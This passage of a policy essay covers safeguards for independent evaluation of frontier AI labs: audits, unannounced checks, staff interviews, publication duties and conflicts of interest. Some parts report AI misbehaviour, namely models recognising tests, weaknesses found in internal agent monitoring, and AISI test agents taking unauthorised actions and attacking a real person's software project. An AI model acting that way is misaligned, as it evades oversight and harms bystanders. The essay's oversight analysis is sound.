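Britain has no such law. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November he said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. An agreement that included the United States would help, because the leading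 labs are American and no British Act can solve that problem. But companies would not have to admit anyone until national laws put the principles into effect.

### Annual audits

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require this. The audits are due whether or not a government office has the staff or the will to start one, whereas a right of access leads to an inspection only if the inspector decides to use it.

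How much an audit can establish depends on what the auditor sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this clear to readers. At the first level, auditors spend a limited time on a particular system and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess the whole organisation, including how it makes decisions about safety. At the fourth, they could rule out deception by the company on any point that mattered. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but do not think the upper two are feasible yet.

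As of January 2026, the first level was the highest anyone had achieved. METR's work at Anthropic probably goes beyond it in some respects, since METR interviewed staff and checked a public statement against a private one. The fourth level requires more than the CQC achieved at Winterbourne View.

Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business or influence from the system it recommends. The proposals are still worth considering, partly because some would restrict these organisations too. They include standard terms that would stop a company from choosing an auditor for its leniency. Illinois will face the same question of who chooses and pays the auditor, and a yearly audit by a firm that wants next year's contract would be a weak check.

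### Checks at times the lab does not choose

An embedded assessor already works at the lab, so her equivalent of a surprise visit is a request made without notice. She might pick a training run, an earlier version of a model or a week of monitoring records at random, and ask to see it the same day. She could also test the public product through an ordinary customer account and compare it with the version the lab supplied for evaluation. These checks would expose a lab that had prepared a favourable sample or weakened a safeguard after the official test.

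METR's new assessment at OpenAI comes fairly close to this. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR decides what to look for in it. Transluce has less freedom, because OpenAI knows the dates and the staff in advance, and the pilot covers a selection of its tests.

Asking for stored records at random burdens a lab much less than interrupting a team of engineers. Customer privacy is a bigger problem, but an assessor can avoid much of it by sampling records of the lab's internal use.

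A model may recognise a test even if its developer had little or no warning of the inspection. Assessors can partly avoid this problem by sampling records of the model's ordinary work, because it was doing a real job at the time. But the records have to be complete, since an assessor who drew samples from a faulty monitoring system would miss whatever the system had missed. In October METR announced that one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses.

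### Private interviews with staff

In a lab, this safeguard would let assessors choose whom to interview, including former employees, and speak to them without a manager present and without telling the company who had talked. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Documents are less useful for this, because an assessor has to know roughly what she is looking for before she asks for a file.

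OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research fall well short of this. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee with a complaint about her manager would probably give up at that point. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it has not yet approved, but this helps only if the assessors know whom to ask for.

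Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule resembles Commissioner Campbell's practice of dropping a patient's complaint when he had no other evidence for it. Looking for other evidence is sensible, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of what happened, but letting the company decide whether the employee's account counts is harder to defend. Apollo can at least publish that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

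METR's fifteen interviews at Anthropic suggest that a lab can spare the staff time. Confidentiality is harder to provide. A decision in a particular training run may be known to only a handful of people, so a published finding about it can identify its source without naming anyone. Laws against retaliation help protect the source, but existing ones leave out many employees. An evaluator may sometimes have to treat what an employee told her as a lead, and publish it only after she has found the same fact in the records.

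### A duty to publish

The CQC left a critical report on Whorlton Hall unpublished, and the American centre has stopped releasing its results on leading models. A duty to publish would require an evaluator to release its conclusions within a fixed time, along with the scope of its work and a list of any access the lab had refused. The lab could ask for redactions, but someone else would decide disputed requests.

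The embedded assessors' contracts already contain part of this. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce can all tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions. Labs also don't always redact heavily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report notes otherwise, none of the four redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Anthropic was much stricter about information on the speed of its research, which is commercially more sensitive.

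Transluce's contract has the most damaging restriction. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about that model. The public can't test an internal model for itself, as it can a released one, so this is where readers most need an assessor's results. The full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which may act on them but is part of the organisation under assessment.

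Even members of Parliament have not been able to see the evidence behind METR's findings on Anthropic. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to the company on 27 November about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, answered on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

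Anthropic's reason is better than the one asylum proprietors gave in 1856 for hiding their fees. If the redacted passages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could help competitors do the same and worsen the danger that METR was measuring. That justifies withholding the passages from the public, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should be the only judge of what they contain. A court-appointed expert or an official with security clearance could read them and check whether the redactions were necessary. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give full reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators. Labs may tell assessors less if more people will read the result, so a duty to publish works best alongside a legal right to the evidence.

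### Limits on staff movement and funding

A lab and an evaluator could agree that assessors may not take a job at the lab for a year or two after assessing it, and that people who recently left the lab may not assess it. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions and compulsory disclosure of financial ties. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also provide for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Such rules would help with inspectors who hope to join the industry, a problem the Australian nursing-home study identified. Evaluators would lose some good recruits under these rules unless somebody paid people to wait.

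These rules would do little about funding. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces links among labs, charities and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that has published conditions for embedded evaluation. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that these charities set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how readers would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

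As he says, his diagram of the links is not exhaustive, and a link does not prove that anyone softened a finding. But some of the ties are large. Unrestricted donations from Anthropic employees made up 32 percent of Transluce's revenue in 2025, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6 percent, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. METR took no payment from Anthropic for assessing its research. But in a passage that Gyges quotes, METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff.

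In November, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic, writing that the company's models might have crossed a threshold sooner than Anthropic had said. This is evidence against the simplest version of this criticism, that evaluators won't contradict their friends at a lab. The ties could still affect what an evaluator decides to investigate, and no published report would reveal that. Bak-Coleman quotes a good test from METR's own conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less after reading full details of the conflict.

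The problem is plainer when a lab pays its evaluator directly. In September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture and also thinks that pooled or government funding would be better. A compulsory levy on all frontier labs, distributed by a public body, would remove each lab's power to reward a particular evaluator, though the labs could still lobby together against the levy.

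### Inspectors from outside the profession

England's rule of thumb in the later nineteenth century was to appoint two medical Commissioners from asylums and one from elsewhere. A team evaluating a lab could likewise include an accident investigator, a financial auditor or a lawyer. Such people can answer many questions about a lab's conduct without knowing how to train a model. An accident investigator can work out when staff first reported a problem, who read the report and how long the model kept running afterwards. She is also less likely than someone from the industry to excuse a practice because every lab follows it.

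Accenture is an outsider in one sense, because it did not come from the small world of AI safety research. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes Accenture's business as helping companies and governments deploy AI, and Accenture's specialist AI firm, Faculty, will lead the work. A company that sells AI services has its own reasons to hope the models turn out to be safe. People from aviation, medicine or financial inspection would be further removed from the industry.

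Outsiders would also be easier to mislead. The magistrates who visited West Auckland in 1842 found everything "in good order" a few hours after the Commissioners had seen men in leg-locks there. Discussing METR's access, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Outsiders therefore need to work alongside specialists. They also need the right to write a separate opinion, because a team that must agree on every sentence will tend to defer to whoever understands the code.

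### A body that answers to Parliament

AISI belongs to a government department, so ministers decide what it may reveal. Narayan, for example, refused to give a running list of the models AISI could test. The reported order that silenced the American centre shows how much worse such control could get. The National Audit Office, which audits Britain's public spending, instead reports to Parliament, and its head is an officer of the House of Commons whom ministers cannot dismiss. An AI inspectorate modelled on it would have a director with a fixed term, a budget approved by Parliament, and the power to publish without a minister's permission.

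Keeping the inspectorate at a distance from ministers might make them less willing to lobby for it. AISI got its access back in October after Narayan privately lobbied the American government. The inspectorate would also need its own arrangements for handling secret intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks, which AISI can get more easily as part of the government. Parliament could divide the work, leaving negotiations with Washington to ministers while the inspectorate decided what to test and what to publish.

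Independence from ministers would not by itself give the inspectorate power over a lab. Byrne's committee is independent of the government, but Anthropic still declined to give it the missing evidence. Of all the safeguards, independence depends most on the others, especially the right of access.

### Leaks and accidents

Deeper access creates dangers that asylum inspection did not. If an evaluator lost a lab's training methods or model weights, a hostile government could obtain them, whereas a Commissioner who gossiped could embarrass a family.

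METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case. According to METR (2026), only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and everyone else at METR refers to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". OpenAI's assessors will use the company's devices on its premises. This makes leaks less likely, but it may let the lab see from device logs which files an assessor opens. A good agreement would restrict who at the lab can look at those logs.

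Evaluators can also do harm during a test. AISI found no damage from its agents' unauthorised actions in July 2026, but one of them had targeted a real software project and put its maintainer at risk, who had presumably not agreed to take part.

AISI published its investigation in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). When its researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked. Instructing an agent to be careful is therefore a poor substitute for a barrier it can't cross. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also produced more statements that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use. Anthropic published its own assessment and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

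Evaluators can prevent most such accidents by keeping agents off the live internet. TechCrunch reported on 9 October that Anthropic was cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet. But an imitation of the internet is less realistic, and a model may detect the imitation. Live tests may sometimes be worth the risk, but the organisation that wants the result should not decide alone. A law that gave AISI a right of access could also require it to get approval for risky tests from someone outside the testing team and to report accidents to an independent investigator.

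### Where custodial inspection gives little guidance

Asylums changed slowly, so a Commissioner's report was still a fair description months later. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Such a rule would prevent cases like Whorlton Hall, where the CQC's rating stayed "good" after inspectors had found serious faults. Brundage and colleagues would also start a new review after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated checks for anything that changes daily. An audit on the Illinois timetable could still cover matters that change more slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release.

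Custodial inspectors nearly always share a country and legal system with the places they inspect. But the most useful evidence about an American lab is on computers in California that a British official has no right to search. AISI could test whatever a company sold in Britain, but it could not compel an engineer in San Francisco to give an interview. AISI's access to training records and staff will therefore depend on American law or American consent for some time.

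The most immediate limit is the number of qualified people. METR used two and a half full-time staff for an assessment that MPs are now asking about, and it is also one of OpenAI's four assessors. If METR made a serious mistake in its methods, it could repeat the mistake at both companies. Money is less scarce than people. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and Accenture and Anthropic plan to spend far more. But they will be hiring from much the same pool as AISI and the labs.

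AI can do some of the work of inspection. Anthropic gave METR free access to models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. This let a small team get through more material than it could have read. The Commissioners had no comparable help with the case-books at Lancaster. But an evaluator who uses a lab's model to examine that lab's records has to check the model's work, and should repeat the important steps with a competitor's model or by hand where she can.
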